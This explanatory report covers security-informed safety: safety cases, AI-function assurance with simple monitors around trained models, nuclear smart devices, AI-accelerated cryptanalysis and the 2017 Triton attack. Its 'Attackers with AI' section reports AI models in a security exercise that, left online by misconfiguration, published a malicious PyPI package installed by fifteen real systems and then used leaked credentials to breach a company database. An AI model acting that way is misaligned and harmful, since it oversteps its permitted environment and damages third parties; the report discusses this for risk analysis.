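# Security-informed safety: joining the safety, cybersecurity and AI assurance of a system

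## Safety, security and AI assurance, and why they interact

Safety engineering aims to keep machines, vehicles and industrial plants from injuring people or damaging property and the natural environment. Computer security aims to protect computers and their data from unauthorized people. The two professions developed separately, with their own standards, regulators and ways of thinking. This separation did limited damage while the computers inside a plant were purpose-built and had no link to the outside, but those conditions have mostly disappeared. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, observed that manufacturers build safety systems from commodity hardware and software and link them with ordinary network equipment, and that the "air gap" supposed to isolate them is often a myth. Kriaa (2016), in her doctoral thesis *Joint safety and security modeling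 for risk assessment in cyber physical systems*, described the same trend in railways that are moving to radio control, offshore oil platforms whose suppliers want remote access to the safety equipment, and hydroelectric plants that operators supervise from a distance.

Someone who breaks into a safety-critical system can use it to injure people, and security-informed safety is the branch of safety engineering that deals with this risk. AI assurance became a third concern when designers began to use software that learned its behaviour from examples for safety-relevant tasks, such as detecting a person in front of a vehicle. The traditional checks in safety and security engineering were not designed for this kind of software.

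### Hazards, threats and the direction of harm

The plates of a metal press close with several tonnes of force. A beam of light runs across the opening, and when a hand breaks the beam, the controller stops the press. The harm to avoid is a crushed hand. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm to people, property or the environment, such as the plates closing while a hand is between them. According to Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (in English, "Not All anquan Is the Same"), ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety terms, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe system can still carry some risk.

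Security engineers use a different set of words. A threat is a person or event that might act against the system, such as a dismissed employee or a ransomware gang. A vulnerability is a weakness that the threat could use, such as a maintenance port with its factory password. A compromise is a state in which an attacker controls or has altered part of the system. Suppose an intruder uses the port to lengthen the delay between the broken beam and the stop. The press may keep working for months without hurting anyone, but the light beam no longer protects people, and the hazard will occur the next time someone carelessly reaches in.

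Bloomfield and his co-authors separate the disciplines by direction, saying that safety protects the environment from the system and security protects the system from the environment. The light beam protects the operator from the press, and the password protects the press from the intruder. Kriaa instead separates them by cause, so that safety covers accidents and security covers malice. The two definitions classify the lengthened delay differently. By direction, the crushed hand is a safety failure whoever or whatever caused it. By cause, it is a security event, and a safety team using this definition has some excuse for leaving it to somebody else. Kriaa avoids this problem by studying every risk that ends in physical harm, whether accidental or malicious. The definition by direction makes the connection between safety and security easier to see, because an attack enters the system from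 the environment and harm goes back out to the environment, although Zhao rightly calls it a concise view and not a complete definition.

Some languages have one word for both safety and security. Kriaa notes German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad*, and Zhao discusses the Chinese word *anquan* (安全). Zhao gives an example of how a single word can lead reviewers to overlook security. The safety case for a self-driving vehicle includes the claim that the system has a mitigation for every hazardous scenario its engineers identified. An attacker gets past the signature check on software updates and installs an update that changes a threshold in the vehicle's perception. Reviewers whose documents call all of this an *anquan* problem may ask whether the list of hazards is complete but never ask for a threat analysis. Having two words doesn't guarantee clarity either, since Kriaa found that electrical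 engineers and nuclear engineers mean different things by "safety" and "security".

### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Bloomfield and colleagues list military systems, offshore oil, rail transport and the nuclear industry among the fields that require one. A safety case is one kind of assurance case, which can argue for any property of a system. For road vehicles, the standard ISO 26262 makes safety cases mandatory, and a later standard, ISO/SAE 21434, calls for security cases (Mohamad, 2023, *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*).

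One common way to lay out such a case is claims, arguments, evidence, or CAE. It descends from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of everyday reasoning, in which a "warrant" connects the facts a speaker offers to the conclusion. In the version that Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016), in *Security informed safety*, set out, a claim is a statement about a property of the system, evidence is the material that supports or refutes it (test results, design documents, records from the field), and an argument is the explicit reason why the evidence bears on the claim. For the press, with invented figures:

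Claim: The press stops before a hand that breaks the light beam can reach the plates.

The argument is that a hand takes at least 0.3 seconds to move from the beam to the plates, so a press that stops within 0.2 seconds stops in time.

Evidence: In 5,000 timed trials on the installed press, the slowest stop took 0.17 seconds.

The case gives no justification for the figure of 0.3 seconds, so CAE treats it as an assumption. The trials support a smaller claim, or subclaim, that the press stops within 0.2 seconds. Real cases consist largely of subclaims, because top-level claims such as "the system is adequately secure" are too vague for any evidence to settle. Engineers break them down until a test or a document can support each of the lowest-level claims. Netkachova and Bloomfield found that a few standard moves recur in real cases, including decomposition, which splits a claim into parts,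 and substitution, which replaces a claim about the real system with a claim about a model of it. Substitution also requires a justification that the model is good enough.

The trials tested the press with the settings it had that day, and the intruder at the maintenance port has since changed one of them. "Someone has altered the stopping delay since the trials" is a defeater, a stated reason why a claim in the case might be false. The case must answer it, perhaps by showing that only two named technicians can change the delay and that the controller logs every change. Both are security claims and need their own evidence. Security was already an unstated assumption of the safety case, which is why Netkachova and Bloomfield call a safety case that ignores security incomplete and unconvincing. The 2013 paper applied the same exercise to the outline case for a whole device.

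### What an AI function adds

A camera and a trained model that recognises hands could replace the light beam. AI-function assurance is the argument that a function performed by a trained model behaves well enough in its intended conditions. It includes arguments about the model's data, testing and updates.

For a conventional controller, engineers write down what the software must do, derive a detailed specification, and check the program against it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, divide the checking into three tasks. The specification has to match the requirements, the program has to match the specification, and anything in the program that derives from neither the requirements nor the specification has to be harmless. The camera cannot be checked this way because nobody can write a full specification of what a hand looks like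 in pixels. Instead, the developers collect labelled pictures and use training to find a rule that fits them. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the resulting behaviour as developed experimentally from a limited (if large) set of examples and opaque to detailed understanding. An assessor cannot read the model and work out what it will do with an oily glove under a flickering lamp. The pictures therefore partly replace the specification, and the case has to include an argument about whether they cover gloves, glare, and the other conditions the press will meet.

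Testing the camera for a long time would give little assurance if failures must be very rare, as Bloomfield and Rushby show. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without failing is about one half. The calculation treats every constant failure rate λ as equally plausible before the test, then weights each one by e^(−λn), the chance that a system with that rate would have passed. The chance of surviving a further *m* hours is then n/(n + m), which is one half when *m* equals *n*. After 10,000 hours without failure, the chance of another billion is about one in 100,000. Aircraft makers have to show a rate of no more than roughly one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running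 at once.

Aircraft can still be certified because engineers also examine the design and gain confidence that it contains few faults or none. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if an assessor is 95 per cent confident of this before testing, *n* hours without failure support about 10*n* more. So 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are enough to support the first 100,000 hours of service, and the record of that service then supports further operation. Assessors lack this prior confidence for a learned function. In the June 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby judged the necessary understanding infeasible for AI at present.

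Testing can support less demanding targets, but only under strict conditions. For a failure rate of one in a thousand uses, for example, testers must draw their cases at random from the conditions the system will really face and judge each outcome correctly. The future must also resemble the past, and Bloomfield and Rushby list software updates and exposure to attack among the things that can break this assumption. Updates matter more for a trained model than for a conventional program. An engineer who changes ten lines of ordinary code can often say which behaviour the change affects, whereas retraining the camera on new pictures of gloves may alter its response to bare hands. The assessor can then infer less about the new version from the hours run on the old one.

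There are two broad responses. The first, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, is to assure the model itself through careful training, restriction and examination. They prefer the second, the dependability perspective, which trusts the model as little as possible and surrounds it with simpler components that engineers can assure in the usual way. One such component is a monitor, which checks another component's behaviour and can restrict or stop it. On the press, the old light beam could remain as a monitor for the camera. This approach is harder to apply where no simple monitor exists. A device that checks whether a self-driving car has overlooked a cyclist must itself detect cyclists, so it will probably contain its own trained model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such systems need both approaches.

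### Random failures and chosen attacks

A relay in the press eventually wears out, and records from thousands of similar relays give engineers a failure rate they can use. Kriaa explains that past accidents are a reliable guide to future ones because hazards are fairly stable over time. Past experience is less useful for predicting attacks, because they depend on the attacker's skills and motives, which change and which the analyst usually does not know.

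Failure probabilities combine differently when an intruder is involved. Suppose the press has two separate stop circuits, each of which fails once in a thousand demands. If they are independent, meaning that neither fails because the other has failed or because both share a cause, then both fail together once in a million demands. That multiplication doesn't hold if an intruder has a password that opens both controllers, because once the first circuit is disabled, the second almost certainly will be too. An accident also needs a failed circuit and a misplaced hand at the same moment, but an intruder can disable the circuits and wait, since sooner or later someone will reach in.

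Safety and security engineers use diagrams that reflect this difference. A fault tree traces a system failure down to the component failures that could cause it, and an attack tree traces an attacker's goal down to the steps that could achieve it. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* that the two treat alternatives differently. If either of two independent faults, with probabilities of 1 and 2 per cent, can stop the light beam from working, the fault tree adds the probabilities and subtracts the overlap, which gives 2.98 per cent. If an attacker has two routes with those chances of success, the attack tree takes the larger figure, 2 per cent, because the attacker will pick the better route. Attack trees also record the cost, effort and skill an attack requires, which have no equivalent for component failures. Kolb and colleagues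 compared fourteen methods for modelling safety and security together and found that none had introduced a new construct for the interaction between them. They concluded that the exact nature of this interaction is "still ill-understood".

Some analysts still assign probabilities to attacks. Kriaa's own method does so, and Netkachova and Bloomfield simulate attacks on infrastructure with an explicit model of the adversary. The resulting figures depend on the attacker the analyst assumed. They can help compare two designs, but they are a poor guide to how often real attacks will occur.

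A trained model's mistakes don't fit neatly into either kind. The camera may misread a certain pattern of glare every time it occurs. The pattern turns up now and then in ordinary use, so an error rate measured there can estimate how often the camera will misread it. An attacker who discovers the pattern can produce it with a lamp at any time, so the measured rate does not apply to attacks.

### Four relations between safety and security measures

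Measures taken for safety can affect security, and vice versa. *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP (Boolean logic Driven Markov Processes)* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, 2010) distinguished four relations between the two, which later writers have widely adopted. Kriaa, whose thesis Bouissou supervised, gives an example of each. The examples about AI functions that follow hers are this report's own.

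In conditional dependency, one property holds only if the other does. Railway signals keep trains apart only while nobody can falsify the data they receive. Security can also depend on safety. After an accident, safety alarms may take priority on the operators' screens and hide the signs of an intrusion. The press camera depends on security in more places than the light beam did, because its protection holds only if nobody has tampered with the training pictures, the stored model or the update channel.

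Mutual reinforcement means that one measure serves both safety and security. Machines that exchange messages often attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, so that the receiver can tell when electrical noise has corrupted it. Anyone can calculate a checksum, so it offers no defence against forgery. A message authentication code does the same job with a secret key, so it detects both corruption and forgery. For an AI function, a digital signature on each approved version of the model could also serve both purposes. It would block a version supplied by an attacker as well as an untested version that a technician loads by mistake.

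Antagonism is a conflict between safety and security requirements. The standard example is the exit door of a restricted building, which should be unlocked for fire safety but locked for security. Kriaa repeats a story about a European luxury car whose doors unlocked after a rollover so that the occupants could get out. The car detected a rollover by the weight on its roof, so thieves jumped on the roof to unlock it, and the car was stolen unusually often. In factories, an emergency stop has to work without anyone logging in first, as Hollerer, Chabrova and colleagues (2022) note in *Combined Modeling Techniques for Safety and Security in Industrial Automation*. Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues say in *The marriage between safety and cybersecurity* that measures which increase safety often decrease security. With the camera, the conflict is likely to be over updates. If someone finds a lighting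 trick that blinds the model, the security team will want to install a retrained version that day, while the safety team will want to repeat weeks of tests because the retrained model may behave differently towards ordinary hands.

In the fourth relation, safety and security do not interact. Its original name was "independence", but safety engineers already use that word for protections that do not fail together, so "no interaction" is clearer. Kriaa's example is redundancy. A second, identical controller helps when the first breaks down but does not improve security, because it has the same vulnerabilities. Likewise, running the same hand-recognition model on two computers protects the operator if one computer fails, but the lighting trick still works just as well. Kriaa argues that such cases are worth identifying because people too easily assume that a safety assessment will pick up security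 risks "naturally".

The redundancy example also shows that these labels are not fixed properties of a measure. The second controller does not change the system's security, but its safety benefit depends on security, since an attacker who can defeat one controller can defeat both. The relation an analyst chooses can change the result. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) reports dramatic differences in a case study when the same events interact in different ways.

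Of the four, people who work in safety seem surest about dependency. In a survey reported in *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018), the 95 respondents agreed that safety depends on security, but reached no clear consensus on whether security depends on safety. They also agreed that safety and security engineers rarely deal with each other when they write requirements or assure a system, and that this harms safety work. So the dependency is widely known, but often nobody is responsible for it. For example, a safety engineer assumes that the stopping delay is secure, and the security engineer may never learn that it protects someone's hand.

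The remedy is to write the assumption down where both safety and security specialists can see it. As Zhao observes, the 2013 paper's subtitle, "If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe", means that a security problem can defeat a safety argument even though it is not a safety problem by nature. This does not require merging the two disciplines. The specialists may build one argument together or keep separate ones and compare them at planned moments. Security-informed safety is safety engineering that counts attacks as causes of harm alongside failures and mistakes. Its safety case explicitly states the claims it relies on about security and, where the system contains AI, about the AI function.

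## A device safety case revised for security, 2013

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets. A smart sensor measures a quantity such as pressure and contains a small computer that processes the reading. In 2013 Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed each claim in an outline safety case for such a device, written without attackers in mind, to see what security would change. The outline describes no particular product, contains no evidence and leaves out compliance with standards and law. It can show where security enters a safety argument, but not how secure any real pump is or what the extra work would cost.

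### The original case

In the outline below, each claim rests on the claims indented beneath it.

- The deployed device delivers its service.
  - It is OK initially.
    - The configured device is OK.
      - The purchased device is OK.
        - The evaluated device is OK.
          - It has the right safety properties, correctly specified and adequately implemented.
          - Its developers have dealt with vulnerabilities and hazards.
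          - Its design is OK and keeps the risks of deployment low.
        - The supply chain delivers a device equivalent to the evaluated one.
    - The users' training is OK.
  - It is OK in future.
    - The device, or a system around it, detects events and responds to them.

The top claim, that the device is "OK", means that it does its job, that people can operate it and that it is safe. The case first splits this claim by time, then traces the claim about the present back from the ward to the factory. A pump on the ward is OK if staff have configured it correctly and know how to use it, and if the hospital bought a good pump. The hospital trusts the purchase because somebody evaluated a pump of the same type. That pump was probably not the one on the ward, so the case also needs the claim that the two are equivalent. Bloomfield and colleagues call this claim tricky to support when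 a digital device has undergone "small" changes.

The claim about the future covers events such as a failed component or a change in the surroundings. The device handles some of these itself and passes others to another system. The original case considers only benign events, which nobody caused on purpose.

### The method and its view of hazards

The revision has four steps. Engineers first write out the safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. They then review how security might affect each claim. Next, they look for security controls, such as access restrictions or independent checks, that could provide an argument and evidence for the affected claims. Finally, they work out how these controls would affect the system's architecture and implementation, and repeat the process, because a control is often new software that can itself fail.

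For the third step, Bloomfield and colleagues used a catalogue of controls from the US standards institute NIST. Under the claim about configuration, for example, they listed separation of duties (no one person can make a critical change alone), least privilege (users get only the access they need) and least functionality (the device runs nothing it does not need). A risk assessment runs alongside the revision, starting from possible attackers and narrowing to specific attack scenarios. It concentrates on severe consequences and on differences from the existing system.

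The method also makes the vague claim "the system is safe and secure" easier to handle by splitting it into issues that concern only security, only safety, or both. A leaked list of patients' names would be only a security issue, and a motor that wears out early would be only a safety issue. The password that protects the pump's dose limits concerns both. The structured case helps to sort the issues, because a security issue also concerns safety if a safety claim depends on it.

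Revising an old case makes sense only if most of the old analysis still holds, and Bloomfield and colleagues think it does. In their view "the hazards remain the same", but the judgement of how likely a hazard is to lead to an accident may change, because the case no longer assumes a benevolent environment. For the pump, the hazard is a dangerous flow rate, whether a worn motor, a nurse's mistake or an intruder causes it. In a 2019 talk, Bloomfield said that an attack can make the causes of a hazard more likely and can also weaken the barriers between the hazard and the accident. An intruder who raises the flow rate and makes the screen show the old rate does both, since a nurse who checks the screen is one of the barriers.

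The 2013 paper is not consistent on this point. Its notes on leaked information refer to "these new hazards", but a leaked design document is only loosely a hazard, since it harms nobody until somebody uses it. An attack that puts a system into a harmful state missing from the original list would be a more serious exception.

### What security changes, claim by claim

Safety cases often leave assumptions about the system's surroundings unstated. Bloomfield and colleagues want the revised case to identify possible attackers, their resources, and the outside protections it relies on, such as a firewall run by the hospital. They also suggest an explicit claim about resilience, the ability to adapt and recover, and add a second top-level claim that the deployed service does not help anyone attack the device itself or other systems. A pump could deliver every dose correctly, and meet every claim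 the original case makes about it, while an intruder used its network connection to reach the ventilator in the next bed.

Security engineers traditionally protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. A safety case already covers integrity and availability, because a pump with corrupted settings or a dead screen does not deliver its service. Confidentiality is new to the safety case and adds two claims. The first is that the system leaks nothing that unacceptably raises the risk of a successful attack. The second is that the system protects information that is valuable in itself, such as a control algorithm. The first claim also applies to the manufacturer's offices, since an attacker could use product details, project records or information about the programming tools.

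The claims about configuration and training keep the same wording but need more support. The hospital might restrict who can use the configuration console and have a second person check each change of settings. Staff need some security awareness and must learn any procedures that changed for security reasons.

The **supply chain** claim also keeps its wording, although Bloomfield and colleagues single it out as particularly significant for security. Originally it meant that ordinary variation between units, and between minor versions, makes no difference. Now it also means that nobody swapped or altered the device on the way. Testing a sample is good evidence against ordinary variation but much weaker evidence against tampering, because an attacker can alter only the pump going to the target.

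The claim about safety properties expands to include security properties, which can conflict with the safety ones. A pump that requires a password before every change is harder to tamper with, but it also delays a nurse who needs to cut the dose immediately. Bloomfield and colleagues expect compromises between security controls and the reliability and availability that safety requires. They also expect more work to show that the critical function keeps running when other software fails. British safety practice requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and they warn that demonstrating this for security risks will be problematic. They do not explain why, but one likely reason is that ALARP involves comparing the cost of a measure with the risk it removes, and the size of that risk depends on which attacker the analyst assumes.

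**Vulnerabilities and hazards.** The original case covers weaknesses in the product, and the revised case also covers each stage of the product's life and each organisation involved. Safety standards already require developers to justify their tools, mainly because tools can produce errors. An attacker could also use a tool to insert malicious code, rig an analysis tool to leave a fault out of its report, or falsify the evidence itself. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest mapping claims and evidence to the organisations responsible for them. The 2019 talk proposed a separate claim that the evidence is trustworthy, with the warning that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive". In practice the recursion probably stops at an organisation the assessor has decided to trust.

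**Design.** The design now has to accommodate the new controls and reduce risks in supply, configuration, use and storage. This may require changing or removing existing features.

In the redrawn case, dashed lines mark every claim that is new or that security affects heavily. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude from the number of these claims that a significant portion of a safety case has to address security explicitly. The count reflects their judgement and does not measure effort. Two of the three worked at Adelard, a consultancy that assesses critical systems and sells software for writing assurance cases, so they had a commercial interest in this conclusion. Still, they give a reason for each change, which readers can check.

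### Smart devices in nuclear plants

In 2017 Bloomfield and colleagues applied the approach to smart devices in nuclear plants, such as radiation monitors, relays and turbine governors. The buyer can adjust a few settings on such a device but cannot reprogram it. Adelard (2022) says the nuclear industry uses off-the-shelf smart devices extensively. Many replace older analogue instruments, and according to a document from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, even a one-for-one replacement can open a route for attack. The new instrument may do the same job but have, for example, a wireless connection that the old one could not have had.

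Britain already had a demanding way to assess these devices. Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation work from ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), which calls for two kinds of argument: that the manufacturer developed the device well ("production excellence"), and that people outside the supplier have examined the finished product ("independent confidence-building"). For the most critical class of device, the guide's examples include source code analysis and statistical testing. Much of the evidence is commercially confidential, so an assessment depends on the manufacturer's cooperation.

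Bloomfield and colleagues went through this process asking what an attacker would change. They began with the threat assumptions and graded attackers on a five-level scale. Level A attackers have no access to the system, such as an unskilled person running programs that others wrote. Level B attackers have physical access, such as an engineer who can plug in a maintenance console without authorisation. Level C attackers have a basic understanding of security engineering and use standard tools and public information. Attackers at levels D and E are experts who can customise tools, obtain proprietary information and influence insiders. Those at level E can also build large test beds and coordinate several attacks. A safety case can then include the assumed attacker level, and Bloomfield and colleagues expected government agencies to advise on the right one.

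For the supply chain, they proposed random or anonymous purchasing, so that a supplier does not know which device is going to a nuclear plant. They also suggested assessing the devices the plant will actually install, not just typical examples, and using digital signatures to show that the code is authentic. The safety assessment itself raised a confidentiality problem, because a capable attacker could learn from it which techniques the assessors used. To find vulnerabilities systematically, they recommended a hazard analysis with added security prompts.

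Bloomfield and colleagues also considered what happens when security and safety requirements conflict. If the threat level rises, the plant may restrict access to a device, and the safety analysis has to show that operators can cope with the extra work. During a safety problem, the plant may relax the security policy, and the security analysis has to show that other measures counter the threats in the meantime. When both problems are serious at once, they found the right policy very uncertain and suggested that operators might need a manual override.

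Smart devices can also undermine independence. A nuclear plant may have two protection systems of different designs so that one fault cannot disable both. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, a group of nuclear regulators and their technical advisers, warns in *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) that if both systems use the same type of smart sensor, they share some software. The warning is about accidental faults, but it applies at least as much to attacks.

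The 2017 paper concluded that the British process already had the necessary parts, including code analysis and detailed audits of suppliers, but that assessment, regulation and device design would all need significant changes. It revised the questions an assessor should ask, but did not report a finished assessment of a real device or establish how often the answers would lead a plant to reject one.

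### Staying OK for decades

Security changes the claim "OK in future" more than most of the other claims. The 2013 revision adds malicious events to the benign ones. It also accounts for security controls weakening over time, even if nobody touches the device, because attackers and their technology improve. The 2017 paper gives the example of cryptographic hash functions, which calculate a short fingerprint of a file so that a computer can detect changes. Researchers have found better attacks that weakened one widely used function after another. A nuclear device may have a design life of decades, so a security claim that was true at certification can become false within that time.

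A newly discovered weakness is usually fixed with a patch, but a patch changes the software that the assessors examined. Energiforsk (2024), a Swedish energy research organisation, notes that digital equipment in nuclear plants often needs regular upgrades and that software brings a risk of unintended changes in function. ONR treats a security update like any other software modification, so the update has to go through the plant's modification process.

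A software patch may invalidate a large amount of statistical test evidence. ONR regards one failure in 10,000 demands as the best reliability that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. If a device failed that often, its chance of passing *n* independent tests would be (1 − 0.0001)^n, which falls to 1 per cent at about 46,000 tests. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software therefore asks for around 50,000 tests without a failure to support the claim with 99 per cent confidence. At one minute per test, that takes about five weeks of continuous running. The task force also requires independent assessment of the final version of the software, and after a patch the version that passed is no longer the final one. ONR also wants all the software retested if it is regenerated by a new version of the compiler, the program that translates source code into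 machine code, unless someone can show that the machine code is unchanged.

Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw in a pressure sensor that can trigger a reactor shutdown. There is good evidence that the installed version works when nobody attacks it, but attackers now have a known way in. A patch fixes the flaw, but much of the evidence is about the unpatched version, so neither version has a complete safety case. The operator might be able to reuse some of the old evidence by showing that the patch affects only the code for network messages and that this code cannot influence the measurement. This is possible only if the designers kept the network code separate from the measurement code from the start.

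ONR acknowledges that fast-changing threats are "difficult to reconcile" with the modification process for safety software. It advises plants to limit their dependence on updates as far as practicable, and to avoid connecting safety systems to anything outside the facility. Fewer connections give an attacker fewer routes in, but they do not help against a device compromised before delivery. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the principle that security should not depend on anything people cannot easily change, on the assumption that any protection will eventually need replacing. This is in tension with ONR's advice, which favours protection that rarely needs updating.

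A plant might satisfy both by putting frequently updated protection outside the device. For example, a filter on the network connection could receive new rules every week without any change to the assessed sensor. The safety case would then have to show that a faulty filter cannot block a shutdown signal. The sensor would also have to be simple enough not to need frequent patches. ONR states that security features inside a safety system must meet the same standard of assurance as the system itself, which is another reason to limit their number.

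Part of the problem is institutional. In 2017, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that safety justification might not match the "tempo" that security requires. In 2022, Adelard reported that British assessors applied the same criteria to every smart device regardless of its complexity, which could make assessments disproportionately slow and expensive. At the end of 2025, *COTS computer-based devices* (Rousse, 2025) still described qualifying off-the-shelf devices as an ongoing challenge for British nuclear licensees. Approving a device again after every patch would therefore be difficult.

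### Attackers with AI

The 2013 paper predicted that attackers would improve but could not predict how fast. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has made them improve much faster, including in cryptography, where designers often count on their work lasting for decades.

A digital signature lets a device check that an update comes from its manufacturer. HAWK was a signature scheme intended to withstand future quantum computers. Its designers had proposed it as a US standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work to recover a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical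 to break, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day.

No product used HAWK, so the attack put no device at risk, and finding such flaws is the purpose of the review. But a device maker might well have cited two years of expert scrutiny as evidence that a signature check would remain secure. If a manufacturer had built HAWK into a sensor with no way to replace it, an attacker who recovered the signing key could have produced updates that the sensor accepted as genuine. The supply-chain claim would also have been weaker, since digital signatures were one of the methods proposed in 2017 for showing that code is authentic.

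Anthropic also reported progress against LEA, a cipher for devices with little computing power. The full cipher scrambles data in 24 rounds and remains unbroken, but the model found an attack on a 13-round version that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best earlier attack required far too much computation to be practical.

Most attackers can exploit ordinary programming errors, so they do not need new mathematics. According to Anthropic, the same model could find and exploit vulnerabilities in "almost every piece of software we pointed it at", including major cryptographic libraries. Smart devices often contain libraries from other companies. Anthropic also says that people are already struggling to check and fix all the bugs that AI models find. A nuclear plant must reassess each change, so it is even less likely to keep up than an ordinary software company.

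The five-level attacker scale also needs to be reconsidered. Levels D and E combine expertise with special tools, inside information and influence over staff. An AI model can now supply much of the expertise and many of the tools. The researcher who supervised the HAWK work, for example, had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. AI cannot so easily supply a plant's confidential drawings or a cooperative employee. Safety cases that dismissed an attack because few people had the skill have therefore weakened more than those that dismissed one because the attacker had to stand next to the device.

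The supply-chain claim has a related problem. In September 2026 Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most software written in Python, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen real systems installed it. The model then used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. The models were carrying out an attack exercise without the safeguards of the released versions, so the incident is weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use, but it shows that an AI system can carry out a supply-chain attack from start to finish. This makes the 2013 concern about malicious code from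 development tools much more concrete for device makers who use public software packages.

Attackers outside the laboratory use AI as well. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations, including cyber operations, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These events are only indirect evidence of the risk to an infusion pump or a reactor sensor, which may have no internet connection and may run unusual software. But a safety case that has to hold for thirty years cannot reasonably assume that attackers will not become more capable in that time.

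Manufacturers can use the same models to search their own code. This helps most before certification, when a correction costs little. Once a device is in service, the manufacturer faces the same choice for every flaw found this way, between leaving a known weakness in place and accepting incomplete evidence. New devices therefore stand to gain more from AI than those already installed.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommended reviewing the claim "OK in future" separately for different periods and recording the assumptions behind each. This advice matters more when attackers are faster. A case could state how long each security control should last, which discoveries would require a new review of the argument, and how quickly the plant could replace the control. If replacing a signature scheme takes five years of design and assessment, the case needs evidence that the old scheme will resist attack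 for at least five years after the first signs of weakness, or a plan for running the plant without it.

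## Triton: an attack on a plant's emergency shutdown system, 2017

In 2017, attackers took control of the emergency shutdown system at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, and installed malicious software later named Triton. The attack injured nobody, because mistakes in Triton caused the plant to shut down. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes it as the first attack designed to allow damage, pollution and deaths if a plant ran in an unsafe condition.

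### Control and shutdown

A chemical plant's control system reads temperatures, pressures and flows and adjusts valves and burners to keep production steady. A safety instrumented system (SIS) is a second set of sensors, computers and valves that takes no part in production. It monitors the plant for a few dangerous conditions, such as excessive pressure in a vessel, and when it detects one, it puts the plant into a safe state, often by cutting off the fuel or the feed. Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack* explains that such systems do nothing from day to day but are always ready to act. E&E News, which reconstructed the Saudi case from interviews and unpublished documents, compares the equipment to a household circuit breaker because it acts automatically.

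A plant needs its SIS most when normal control has failed. If one computer handled both normal control and emergency shutdown, a single fault could raise the pressure and also prevent the shutdown. Separating them also keeps the safety program small, so engineers can test it thoroughly and seldom need to change it.

Keeping the control and safety systems separate once gave some protection against sabotage too. In *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019) imagine a disgruntled employee who must tamper with both systems to make a storage tank overflow. That would be fairly simple for someone who knew the instruments and could reach them, so plants relied on fences, locks and vetting staff. But many plants have since linked the two systems, for example so that operators can see the state of the safety system on their ordinary screens, and someone who has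 never visited the site may be able to use the same link.

### Two shutdowns in one summer

According to Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), the attackers were inside the company's office network by May 2017. On 2 June their software accidentally tripped one of the plant's safety controllers, a Triconex model made by Schneider Electric, and the refinery stopped for a week. Schneider's specialists tested the controller on site and took it back to their laboratory, where they found nothing very unusual. They attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure. The plant restarted, and the attackers kept their access for another two months.

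At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six controllers began a safety shutdown. The engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. Investigators later found that the redundant processors inside the controllers had detected a mismatch between their copies of the program. The FBI blames bugs in Triton. A check against accidental corruption had therefore exposed a deliberate change, so one measure served both safety and security. The plant could not have relied on it, though, because better-written malware might have passed the check.

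The second outage lasted ten days. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000. That looks too low if the whole complex stopped, since E&E News gives the company's annual sales as more than $9 billion, or about $25 million a day. But E&E News also reports that only part of the complex went offline.

This time the company investigated further and called in a team from Saudi Aramco, the state oil company and part-owner of the plant. There was unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, and the team soon found the Triton files. At first nobody could rule out an insider. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the attack was not fully understood until November, when the security company Dragos completed its analysis of the malware.

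Analysts who spoke to E&E News considered the June investigation a missed opportunity. The specialists had looked for a reason a safety device might fail, and a mechanical fault was a plausible one. *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, lists "It is obvious when I have been attacked" as a mistaken assumption. A safety case that counted attacks among the causes of failure could have required a security examination after any unexplained trip, before the plant restarted. That rule would have been expensive to follow, at $25 million for each day of shutdown.

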